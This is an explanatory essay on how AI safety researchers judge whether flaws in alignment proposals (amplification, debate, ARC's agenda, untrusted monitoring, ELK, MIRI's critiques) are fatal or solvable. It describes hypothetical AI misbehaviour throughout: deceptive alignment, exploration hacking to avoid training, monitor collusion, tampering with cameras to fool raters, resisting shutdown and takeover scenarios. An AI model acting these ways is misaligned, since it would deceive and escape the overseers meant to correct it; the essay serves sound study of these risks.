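# Fatal flaws and solvable subproblems in AI safety proposals: how researchers tell them apart, and where they have disagreed

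## What it means to call a flaw fatal

AI safety researchers propose methods for building AI systems that do what people want, and other researchers look for ways those methods could fail. When someone finds a problem, some people often conclude that the proposal cannot work, while others treat the problem as one more thing to solve. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described this pattern in a short post, where he called the first reading a "fatal flaw" and the second a subproblem. He had no general view on which side tends to be right, but he thought it worth looking for rules of thumb that would predict which problems turn out to be fatal.

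His examples come from four lines of work:

- Iterated amplification trains an AI to imitate a person who has many copies of the previous AI as helpers, and then repeats the step with the new AI. Paul Christiano, who proposed it, believed for a while that researchers could fix its known problems and end up with a method that would keep working for very powerful systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, did not. Greenblatt thinks hindsight favours Yudkowsky here, though his post states that view without arguing for it.
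- Debate trains AIs to argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, in the hope that honest argument wins. Critics point to the limits of what a human judge can understand, and to exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain behaviour during training so that training cannot reinforce it. Some researchers expect to solve these problems. Others take them as a reason to use debate only at intermediate levels of capability.
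- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, wants to find "heuristic explanations" automatically, meaning formal but unproved accounts of why a neural network behaves as it does, and to use them to catch dangerous behaviour that testing would miss. ARC thinks it can patch the known gaps in this plan. Greenblatt and David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubt it.
- Untrusted monitoring sets one powerful AI, which may itself be unsafe, to watch another. The two might collude, and the monitor might use exploration hacking to avoid learning its job properly.

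### Fatal to which claim?

A fatal flaw is a problem that no repair can remove while the proposal keeps its stated objective and central idea. A solvable subproblem is one that further work can remove without giving up either. Both labels are predictions until someone has done the work, and "fatal" is harder to confirm. One successful repair shows that a problem was solvable, but showing that a flaw is fatal requires a general reason why no repair can work, since the next attempt might succeed however many have failed.

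Whether a flaw is fatal depends heavily on what counts as the proposal's central idea. Suppose a developer builds a catastrophe detector, C, which reads an AI's output and estimates the probability that it would lead to catastrophe. The developer runs the AI, M, on many inputs x, averages C(M(x)), and trains M until the average is very low. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes two serious problems with this scheme. If M is smarter than C, M can find catastrophic outputs that C scores as harmless. And even with a perfect detector, the method would be too slow if catastrophes were rare. If one input in a million leads to disaster, a random sample of a thousand inputs will contain no such input about 99.9 per cent of the time, and the measured risk will be zero.

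ARC believes its agenda can deal with these problems. For the second, the rarity of catastrophes, it hopes to still estimate the risk and train the network to reduce it, but to replace random sampling with a calculation from the network's internal workings. So the rarity of catastrophes may be fatal to the proposal if it is defined as estimating the risk by sampling, but a subproblem if it is defined as estimating the risk by any method. Two researchers could therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether the original proposal survived.

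Whether a flaw is fatal depends at least as much on the proposal's objective as on its central idea. The most ambitious proposals aim for a solution that works in the worst case, is scalable and is competitive, and a flaw can defeat any one of those claims without defeating the others.

A worst-case solution is a method meant to work however unfavourably the AI's training turns out, within stated assumptions. Christiano explained the idea in 2021 in *My research methodology*. He wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, where an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it, so he set out to find training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in such misalignment. He said that this is a much higher bar than working in practice and that it might be impossible to meet. A story does not count against a method if it contradicts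 known facts about the world or violates an assumption the researcher has openly adopted.

A scalable method keeps working as AI systems become far more capable than people, without needing a new idea. Having a programmer read every line of an AI's code before running it may be a good safeguard today, but it is not scalable, because the AI will eventually write code whose purpose no programmer can work out.

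A method is competitive if using it makes an AI only slightly more expensive to build and only slightly less capable. This matters because if safety is very expensive, somebody will probably build the cheaper and less safe system. Christiano rejected methods that fail this test, just as he rejected ones that lead to egregious misalignment, and he said it matters a great deal whether the safe version of a training process costs 1.01 times as much as the ordinary one or 101 times as much. Researchers may not be able to tell which from theory alone, so they can miss this kind of flaw until somebody runs the experiment.

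Much of the difficulty in meeting the worst-case standard comes from deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training because this serves some other goal. In a simple version from *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which Matolcsi wrote after leaving ARC in January 2025, an AI wants to acquire power and recognises that pretending to be nice during testing will help. Its test results could look the same as those of a well-disposed AI. Any method that relies only on watching behaviour therefore falls short of the worst-case standard, even if no real system ever deceives its testers this way.

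Some apparent disagreements shrink once the objective is stated. If sufficiently superhuman models could always defeat debate through exploration hacking, that would be fatal to debate as a scalable solution. A developer could still use debate with today's models, or somewhat stronger ones, as long as there is evidence that those models are not exploration hacking. Greenblatt separates the monitoring example from the rest on these grounds, because nobody is promising that monitoring is a worst-case solution, and the question is whether it helps much without a more varied set of safeguards around it. Matolcsi makes a similar distinction about ARC's work. He is very doubtful that the full plan will produce a principled, scalable solution, but he sees a decent chance that the attempt will produce some useful empirical technique.

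This flexibility is easy to abuse. Someone can defend any proposal indefinitely by retreating to a weaker objective each time a critic finds a flaw. Critics can also reject any safeguard, however modest its aim, by holding it to the worst-case standard. The objective therefore has to be stated before anyone argues about the flaw.

### Four objections that go by the same name

Researchers use the word "fatal" for at least four different situations, and it fits some much better than others.

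A counterexample is a specific, consistent story in which people follow a proposal and it still fails. Christiano gives one for training on human feedback. An AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after any course of action, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI then searches for plans whose videos would get high ratings. If the AI understands the world better than the people rating it, one available plan may be to quietly gather resources, take control of the cameras and show a pleasing fiction. The fiction can look better than any real future, so the search picks that plan. Christiano did not claim to know whether or when this would happen. But he wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and he could find no contradiction in the story, so he looked for a different method.

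The story is a counterexample to one version of the idea, in which people rate the videos unaided. A natural repair is to train AI assistants to point out consequences the raters have missed, and amplification and debate are both repairs of this kind. Showing whether the assistants are good enough would take another counterexample or argument. A counterexample can also turn out to be flawed. Christiano describes one of his own, against a later method, in which the AI predicts the world by simulating it in fine physical detail. On reflection, he realized this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then found that a more complicated version of the story raised the same difficulty for the method, so the objection still held.

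An unproved assumption is a weaker ground for rejection. ARC's recent work relies on the "matching sampling principle", which holds, roughly, that a mechanistic method can always estimate a network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling can. Sampling, the usual method, runs the network on random inputs and takes the mean. A mechanistic method instead works from the network's internal parameters, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by a researcher on the project, describes the principle as a conjecture.

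There is some evidence for the principle. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of the agenda by a member of ARC, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network more efficiently than sampling does. However, that result is an average over networks with random parameters, and training makes a network's parameters far from random. A critic can fairly say that nobody has shown the principle to hold where it is needed. But relying on the principle is a fatal flaw only if the principle is false, not just unproven, and the plan cannot work without it.

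Sometimes a proposal lacks a component that nobody can yet specify. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the problem with the example of a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and an AI system is excellent at predicting what they will show. The AI might predict an intact diamond on the screen because the diamond will stay where it is, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The picture is the same in both cases, so looking at it cannot tell them apart. ARC wants a tool, mechanistic anomaly detection, that detects when a good result has come about by the wrong mechanism.

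The *Mike's-Eye View*, written by a member of ARC, says that such a tool would cure deceptive alignment if it worked. It also says that nobody has managed to turn the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that its author cannot begin to explain how the tool would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic. This kind of objection is hard to assess, because nobody can prove that a tool with no specification works or construct a counterexample to it. The lack of a refutation should therefore reassure us very little. However, the *Mike's-Eye View* lists the tool as an optional part of ARC's plan, so its absence need not be fatal to the rest.

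Components can also depend on one another. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that finding explanations would become a well-posed and "plausibly tractable" search problem, given a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check candidates. The tractability claim is an unproved assumption. The definition is a missing component, and until someone supplies it, there is little to test the assumption against.

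An impossibility argument has the strongest conclusion, that every method of a certain kind must fail, whatever its details. The clearest example in ARC's work comes from cryptography. According to the *Mike's-Eye View*, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power could learn anything from the finished code except which outputs go with which inputs. A neural network is also a kind of program, so if its parameters were scrambled in this way, no method of inspecting the finished network could reveal a dangerous plan inside it.

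ARC accepts this argument within its scope. Its response is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears, before the finished parameters could conceal it. This keeps the objective but changes the method so that the argument no longer applies. ARC has not shown that watching training is enough, but the example shows that an impossibility argument applies only when its premises hold. A researcher who hears "impossible" should therefore ask which premise the proposal could drop. Such arguments are scarce, and someone replying to Greenblatt complained that the field has no body of clear and widely accepted obstructions to draw on.

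### What each mistake costs

Someone who wrongly calls a flaw fatal may throw away a method that would have worked. This loss is easy to underestimate because a plan can be worth pursuing even when it will probably fail. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent, and thought that high enough to gamble on. Matolcsi reports that people at ARC usually give their ambitious plans a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success. He agrees that such odds would clearly justify the work, but his own estimate is much lower. A critic who has shown only that a plan will probably fail, and not that it cannot work, has not yet given anyone a reason to stop pursuing it.

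The opposite mistake is to treat a fatal flaw as one more problem to solve, and its most visible effect is wasted time. One commenter on Greenblatt's post suspected that many people spend over a year failing to fix a flaw and still refuse to abandon the idea, while many others dismiss an idea after less than an hour. The time isn't always entirely wasted, since research on a hopeless plan can produce useful results. Matolcsi still thinks the hope of such results is a poor reason to choose a plan, and he believes that people at ARC would do something else with their careers if they shared his view of its chances.

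Relying on an unworkable method is riskier than studying one. Researchers can drop a failed line of work, and others can return to an idea that the field abandoned too soon. A company that deploys a powerful AI because it trusts a faulty safety method may be unable to undo the mistake. If the method cannot detect deceptive alignment, a deceptively aligned AI will pass its tests, and the company will get no warning from them. It is therefore reasonable to require much stronger evidence before depending on a method than before spending another year studying it. A researcher can consistently believe that a problem looks solvable enough to work on and that nobody should deploy anything on the assumption that it has a solution.

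## The case for rejecting a plan that does not face the hardest problem

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that researchers can reject most safety proposals without working through the details. They think a few problems are so hard and unavoidable that researchers should first ask what any plan does about them. A plan that does nothing about them will, in their view, fail even if it solves every other problem. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded.

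In 2022 Yudkowsky set out the problems in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered points. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He would accept an AGI that could do something decisive for the world if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for a proof of safety, or for an AI whose values match ours exactly. He also says that none of the problems is unsolvable in principle. He thinks researchers could probably build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

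He denies that anyone is on course to find those solutions in time. So the items on his list are not fatal flaws in the strict sense, but they become fatal to a plan that needs a solution and offers neither a way to find one nor the time to do so.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from the lack of second chances. At some level of capability, an unaligned AI, meaning one that does not pursue what its operators want, will be able to kill everyone. One of his examples is an AI that can design a nanomachine, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients. He calls the first run of a system this capable the "first critical try". Researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems before then, but if that try fails, nobody will be left to learn from it.

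Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot avoid this test by building only weak AI, because the hardware is everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. He expects that about two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He concludes that somebody has to use an AGI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI systems. He does not recommend this and uses it only to show how much power such an act would need. He is confident that any act powerful enough to stop everyone else would be unsafe to attempt with an unaligned AI.

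Developers therefore have to train the AI in one setting and rely on it in another. They cannot teach an AI not to kill them by letting it try and marking the attempt as wrong. They have to train it while its mistakes are harmless and hope that its good behaviour carries over to a setting where they are not. Yudkowsky expects this to fail for several reasons:

- Some problems appear late. An AI has to be fairly capable before it can deliberately deceive its programmers. If deception is about average in how early it appears, then roughly half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it does.
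- Training rewards outward behaviour, and nobody has a general way to put a chosen goal inside an AI or to check that it is there. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and humans went on to invent contraception.
- The world corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An AI with a false belief makes predictions that fail, while an AI with a bad goal can do well on every test. Yudkowsky expects an AI's capabilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does.
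- An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. MIRI tried to find a formula for an agent that would accept being shut down without actively seeking it, and failed.

If he is right, every plan faces these problems, because they come from training a powerful AI by any method. But the evidence for them is uneven. The argument from natural selection rests on a single case, and Soares himself has an imaginary critic raise the obvious objection that natural selection never tried to make humans care about their genes, so a little cleverness in exposing and correcting bad goals might be enough for an AI. Other critics point out that a few thousand examples of following instructions greatly improved the behaviour of language models on a wide range of tasks. This suggests that teaching a model to behave well is easier than teaching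 it a new skill.

Soares does not accept this as evidence against him. He never predicted that ethical questions would be unusually hard for language models, and he expects researchers to get little more warning than they already have. His position is consistent, but if we can learn little about strong systems from good behaviour in weak ones, much of the case has to rest on theory and on analogies such as the one with evolution.

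### Where Soares thinks the difficulty went

Soares applied this way of thinking to about a dozen research programmes in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He challenged all of them on the "sharp left turn", his term for when an AI's abilities suddenly start to work far outside the situations it was trained on and its alignment does not keep up. Most of the post consists of imagined conversations with the researchers, and he warned that he had probably misunderstood some of their proposals.

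One of the imaginary researchers, Greenblatt, defends a plan based on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows, including things its overseers cannot check. While developers train the main AI, they also train a second system, a decoder, to report what the main AI knows. The decoder can give a warning as soon as the main AI starts to consider deception. A third system then uses the decoder's reports to provoke the bad behaviour during training, so that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, can remove it. The imaginary Greenblatt thinks this is a modest requirement, because if gradient descent can create a mind, a similar process should be able to decode it.

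Soares sees two ways this plan could fail at the sharp left turn. First, the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as most of humanity's recent technological knowledge built up in culture rather than in genes. Developers might then have no quick way to train out the problems that come with those abilities. Second, the AI might start to think in concepts that the decoder cannot interpret. He compares this to scanning animal brains throughout evolution. The scans might accurately show what a primate sees but be of little use once its descendants start to reason about abstract mathematics.

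But suppose the decoder does keep up. If it can interpret a powerful and alien mind, it is probably a very capable AI itself. Someone has to make sure that it reports honestly and keeps doing so through its own sharp left turn. The original problem of keeping a powerful AI pointed at a goal that people chose therefore applies to the decoder too.

In another dialogue, an imaginary Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests training AIs to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI keep pursuing even a simple physical goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to specify than diamond. The proposal would help only if truthfulness had a property that made it more likely than other goals to survive the sharp left turn, and Soares had not heard anyone name such a property without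 prompting.

Soares has shown that the difficulty can move from one part of a plan to another, but it may also shrink when it moves. A decoder that only translates might be easier to keep honest than an AI that acts in the world, and Soares offers no proof that it isn't. His argument also depends on the sharp left turn. He says the ELK plan assumes that most of an AI's abilities come from slow gradient descent, which he describes as assuming the hard problem away. Someone who expects abilities to keep coming from gradient descent could reply that the plan addresses the problem that will actually arise. That person and Soares would disagree mainly about how AI will develop, and only secondarily about ELK.

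### Why progress elsewhere does not help

Soares's verdicts rest partly on simple arithmetic. Suppose a plan needs solutions to two problems, one hard and one easy, and researchers have a 2 per cent chance of solving the hard one. Even if they raise their chance of solving the easy one from 50 per cent to certainty, the plan still has at most a 2 per cent chance of working. Work on the easy problem can therefore look like steady progress for years while the plan's chance of success stays at or below 2 per cent.

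The limit holds only if the hard problem is necessary and work on the easy one does not make it more tractable. Soares allows for this by supporting interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, which he doubts will solve the hard problem by itself but expects to strengthen whatever plan eventually does. He also says that solving the sharp left turn would not be sufficient, and he endorses work on other real problems. He is not asking others to stop such work, but he says it should not count as a plan.

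Soares's test also lets him praise work that he does not expect to succeed. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, hopes to show that the world itself determines which concepts are useful, which could let people identify and select the concepts inside an AI. Soares doubts the central hypothesis, but he praises the work because its success would solve a large part of the hard problem. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated agendas of that kind, he says, he would start to think the odds were good even if he doubted each one. He saw only a handful, and he summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed".

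### Weak when it must be safe, strong when it must be useful

Yudkowsky often complains that people describe their plans too vaguely for anyone to find the flaw. The defender of a plan imagines a weak system when a critic asks whether the AI would be dangerous, then a strong one when the critic asks whether it would be useful. Each answer sounds reasonable, but no single AI fits both.

A plan to have an AI help with alignment research can sound both safe and powerful if its defender doesn't specify the AI's task. An AI that summarises papers and checks code sounds safe, but it may not solve alignment. If the AI instead invents methods that no person would have thought of, it may be able to deceive the people checking its work. Yudkowsky therefore wants the defender to name a task. He says many proposals fail once someone asks how to use them to align an AI that could shut down every GPU in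 the world.

Soares makes a similar complaint about researcher Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into many narrow services. Soares says that either the services are too limited to matter or one of them has enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem again.

The complaint is a good reason to demand a more precise plan, but it refutes a plan only if no AI can be both strong enough to help a great deal and too weak to take over. Yudkowsky thinks no such AI can exist, because anything that stops other developers must be extremely powerful. Critics have named less dramatic uses for AI, such as doing safety research and helping to set up regulators and monitoring systems. In the MIRI list, he argues that modest proposals like these will not stop a less careful company from destroying the world a few months later.

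In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to the list, Christiano rejected the demand for a single decisive act. He argued that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise have exploited to grow. These could work together, and none has to be enough alone. If he is right, a plan can be useful without containing a pivotal act, and a defender's failure to name one does not show that the plan fails.

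### Learning before the critical try

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, test possible remedies and measure how well they understand a network. But nothing forces them to finish, because a company can build an AGI without having solved alignment. Christiano thought the lack of a second chance made the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

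Yudkowsky says in the same list that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so he does not hold the extreme version of the second claim. The disagreement is over whether that information will be enough.

One reason good behaviour might carry over from harmless systems to lethal ones is that developers do not have to jump straight from one to the other. They can gradually increase an AI's independence, the length of its tasks and the stakes, and use each system to help supervise the next before giving the new one any power. Good behaviour then has to carry over only to a slightly different situation at each step.

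The stepwise approach works best if capabilities rise smoothly, and some may not. A network can get slowly better at multiplication by memorising more examples, then suddenly get much better once it learns a general procedure. A supervisor that had only memorised examples would be little help in checking a system that had learned the procedure. The approach also takes time, which Yudkowsky does not think a careful developer will have. And it requires each supervisor to pass on what people wanted without adding errors. Yudkowsky doubted that this would happen when he criticised iterated amplification.

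In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, questioned whether a first critical try has to happen at all. He tied the idea to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. Everyone in the dispute can accept that a mistake at that point would be irreversible and still disagree about whether any single system will reach it and how much people will know by then.

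### The argument restated in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They divide the future into "Before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "After", when an attempt to kill everyone would succeed, so AI must never make one. People can test their methods only Before, but they need those methods to work After.

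This version relies less on a sudden jump in ability than the 2022 list, which treated fast capability gains as likely and expected them to break many safeguards at once. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page in the book's online supplement, says the authors' concerns do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow, because even an AI that improves slowly will at some point gain an option it did not have before.

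The supplement illustrates the problem by asking you to imagine that you are thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of your country. You could test him first as the mock dictator of your town. But the townspeople would be watching and could still beat him up and take the job away, so he might behave well there and order the army to intimidate parliament once he ruled the country. Researchers could try to convince an AI that it really had the chance to take over. To trust the result, though, they would need a theory of how AI minds work and change as they grow more powerful, and they could not fully test that theory in advance.

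An alignment researcher objected to this analogy in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said that in reality there will be many generations of Bobs, each doing real work with more responsibility than the last. One might run a town, a later one a province and only a much later one the country. For Yudkowsky and Soares to be right about the lack of warning, AIs that still fail at other tasks would have to hide their intentions perfectly at every stage. He did not rule out disaster, since people might explain the warnings away, but he thought humanity would then have had "many shots and missed them all".

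Others in the discussion replied that developers can improve their training and monitoring each time they catch an AI scheming, but cannot test whether the improved methods work on an AI capable of taking over until such an AI exists. They added that a capable schemer would not give itself away by trying too early. The critic answered that this scenario requires a model to develop hidden goals, care about nothing except takeover, identify with future models and wait several generations for one of them to act. He expected the tendency to act covertly to change gradually from one generation to the next, which would make it visible long before superintelligence.

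Collier argued in *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine *Asterisk*, that continuous progress would give humanity more than one shot. A MIRI researcher disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth, with time for only one attempt to deflect it. Earlier space missions would have taught people a great deal, but would not give them a second attempt. He argued that having only one shot does not make earlier work useless, and he described current work as insufficient but not irrelevant.

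The asteroid comparison settles less than it seems to, because a failure is final by definition once an AI can certainly take over. In her reply to him, Collier questioned whether every misaligned superintelligence would have that ability. Taking over the world might depend on biological experiments that are slow however clever the AI is, and on how well people and other AIs respond. She thought there could be a wide range of capability levels at which AIs outperform human experts but still cannot take over alone. She agreed that the chance of everyone dying might be unacceptably high, but objected to the claim that no current plan can work, which requires a much stronger argument.

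How long that range lasts could matter a great deal even if it ends in a critical try. One commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* guessed that three years of working with near-human AGIs would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Someone can therefore accept that the last step is untested and still think slow progress changes the odds.

Some researchers now doubt that the last step will come as a single event. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that fewer people now think alignment has to be right the first time. It quotes Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and thinks developers can improve their safeguards gradually as the models improve. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, argues that developers can fail many times and recover, because no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He says that new models need too much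 capital and improve too slowly during training for that to happen, and that progress so far has been very smooth. His argument depends on these conditions lasting. The view's growing popularity is weak evidence for it, since Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that the period before the critical try could look manageable.

The newer optimism often relies on AI systems to do much of the alignment research. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that this is an untried method for a problem of unknown difficulty, and that everyone dies if it fails. People may also find it harder to tell whether the work is going well as they hand more of it to AI. These objections shift the burden of proof back to anyone who wants to rely on the method, though they do not show that it will fail.

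Neither side has found a test that the other accepts. The AI company Mechanize complained, in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The critic in the Bob discussion asked what evidence from current AIs would change their expectations. One person who shared their concerns said he would change his view substantially if models almost never failed safety tests they were capable of passing, or if researchers fully understood GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019. Another warned against the first of these, because developers who keep working until the measurable failures disappear may mistake that for progress on failures they can't measure.

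## The case for repairing a proposal one failure at a time

Christiano asks even more of a proposal than Yudkowsky and Soares do, because he wants a method that works in the worst case. But he starts by looking for one specific way the proposal could fail, rather than by asking whether it addresses the hardest problem. He then changes the proposal to prevent that failure and looks for the next one. *My research methodology* describes this as a routine that a researcher can carry out mostly on paper.

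### The procedure

Christiano starts from a "benchmark", an ordinary way of training a capable AI with no special effort to make it safe. A safe alternative has to perform about as well as the benchmark at about the same cost. He then repeats four steps:

1. Propose an algorithm that might produce a safe AI.
2. Look for a plausible story in which somebody uses the algorithm and gets an AI that is either egregiously misaligned or unable to compete with the benchmark.
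3. Add detail to the story until it contradicts itself or a known fact, or until it looks like something that could really happen.
4. If the story collapses, look for another one. If it holds up, repair the algorithm or replace it.

The algorithm and the failure story both start out vague. Christiano first looks for a single story in which a whole family of algorithms fails. If he can't find one, he specifies the algorithm more precisely, which makes failures easier to find. If he still can't find a failure once the algorithm is precise enough to program, it is ready for experiments.

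By 2021 he had repeated this process several times. After ruling out unaided human ratings because of the camera story, he considered giving the raters AI assistants, as in iterated amplification. But he could tell a story in which the main AI learns things from its data that no team of assistants could work out in small steps. He then turned to imitative generalisation, in which a computer searches for an account of the data that people and their assistants can understand and use to make predictions.

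The procedure suits claims of the form "some algorithm is safe in every plausible world". Nobody can check every world, but a researcher can list the worlds that broke earlier algorithms, design a new algorithm that works in all of them, and then search for another world that breaks it. A commenter on the post pointed out that computer scientists use the same approach to generate programs automatically. Each round can also be quick, because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm might fail than to work out how it behaves in practice.

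A counterexample found this way defeats one version of a proposal, or one family of versions, and Christiano usually responds by trying another. If he runs out of new algorithms, he tries to combine the surviving stories of failure into a general account of why alignment might be impossible. He counts that as a second kind of success, because it would show what extra assumption about the world any working method would need. He can therefore treat a flaw as a subproblem without first deciding whether it is fatal.

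### When a story is plausible enough

The procedure depends heavily on which stories of failure count. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the post for his newsletter, worried that one story might rule out every algorithm. In that story, whatever algorithm people use, they fail to consider some circumstance. The AI has learned a rule of thumb that works in all the circumstances they did consider, and it does something terrible in the one they missed. Shah could not see how this differed from the stories that Christiano accepted.

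Christiano replied that this was roughly where he would start. He considers a story plausible if there is some plausible way to fill in all its details. For Shah's story, he would ask what the AI had learned, why this did well in training, and why the new circumstance leads the AI to kill people. He might then rule out the story by showing that a different model would have done even better in training or been easier to learn. If the details he has chosen contradict one another, he tries different ones.

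Christiano questions a story about how a proposal could fail only a limited number of times before he accepts it as plausible enough, because nobody can fill in every detail of a system with a billion parameters. He said he has a "pretty low bar". The story doesn't have to be likely, and he treats it as plausible until something shows that it isn't.

Another commenter asked whether this differed from worrying about everything that is logically and physically possible. Christiano saw a spectrum and didn't think he needed to draw a firm line on it. He hoped that as the algorithms improved, the best remaining failure story would become less plausible until it was obviously not worth worrying about.

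Shah liked the method but said it required so much intuition that he didn't think he could use it himself. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* describes the published accounts of the method as a high-level picture that lacks detail about the steps. As a result, the method is better for generating ideas than for settling disputes. Two researchers can both follow it and still disagree about whether a proposal is broken, because one accepts a story that the other thinks needs more detail.

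### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), known as the ELK report, is the fullest published example of repairing a proposal one failure at a time. It presents the research as a game between a builder, who proposes ways to train an AI to report what it knows, and a breaker, who describes cases in which the training goes wrong.

The game is set in the vault with the diamond. A "predictor" takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI picks actions whose predicted videos look good to people, and some of these actions are too complicated for anybody to follow. They might include swapping the diamond for a fake. The owner could install more cameras, but would then have to keep adding to them as the AI found new ways to fool them.

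The predictor must in some sense represent the swap, since it correctly predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The reporter has much the same function as the decoder in the plan that Soares criticised.

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell exactly what happened. The reporter learns to give the same answers people give. The builder hopes it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI does things that people can't follow.

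To attack this, the breaker has to say how the predictor works. The breaker supposes that both the predictor and the people use a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, so that evidence about some variables gives probabilities for the others. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is. Two very different reporters could then come out of the training:

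- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. If the predictor's state puts the diamond in a robber's bag, this reporter answers that the diamond is gone.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person would conclude from them. If the video shows a diamond, this reporter answers that the diamond is there.

Suppose the training set contains ten thousand easy questions. The human simulator and the direct translator both answer all of them correctly, so their scores don't favour the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. Their answers differ only when a strong AI fools the camera, which is when the owner needs the truth. If the people labelling the data made mistakes, the human simulator would copy them and score higher than the direct translator.

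This does not show that training would produce the human simulator. The authors thought it plausible at first sight that the reporter would learn to translate. They rejected the proposal because they had no argument that it would, and a worst-case solution needs one.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also restricts what the breaker can use as a counterexample. A counterexample counts only if the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a concrete question whose answer the AI knows. The question can be whether a diamond is in a room, but not whether a borderline case counts as tampering. This restriction let the researchers make progress without a formal definition of knowledge.

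### Repairing the training data

The builder's next idea is to include training cases that would fool an ordinary observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to trick other people, and labels the data truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training, which gives the direct translator an advantage.

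The breaker responds with a better human simulator. This simulator uses only human concepts, but applies them more thoroughly than any one person and checks all hundred weaknesses. It detects every trick a human operator could invent, or at least every one the predictor recognises. It still misses an attack based on some fact about transistors that no person knows, so the owner is no safer against an AI that has discovered such a fact.

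The builder then tries to improve what people know by giving them AI assistants, which could help them run experiments and test new hypotheses, as researchers hope to do with amplification or debate. For the sake of argument, the authors assume that the assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. With this help, the operators can produce tricks and correct labels that are beyond ordinary human understanding.

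This time the breaker replies that gradient descent built the predictor's knowledge, and nothing guarantees that people and assistants can reach the same knowledge by scientific reasoning with a similar amount of computation. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take much more computation to train. If the assistants run out of computation before they catch up with the predictor, the reporter can simulate a very well-informed person and still miss what the predictor knows.

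This counterexample works only because the solution has to be competitive. Somebody willing to spend far more on safety than on the AI itself could reject the counterexample. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Christiano said that his emphasis on competitiveness was probably the biggest difference between him and Yudkowsky, for whom it was much less central.

The builder responds to the objection that doing science is too slow by proposing imitative generalisation, in which a computer's search replaces that work. The breaker replies that the best account the search finds might contain nothing corresponding to a diamond or a robber. People could use that account to predict the video perfectly and still not know how to label what happened in the vault.

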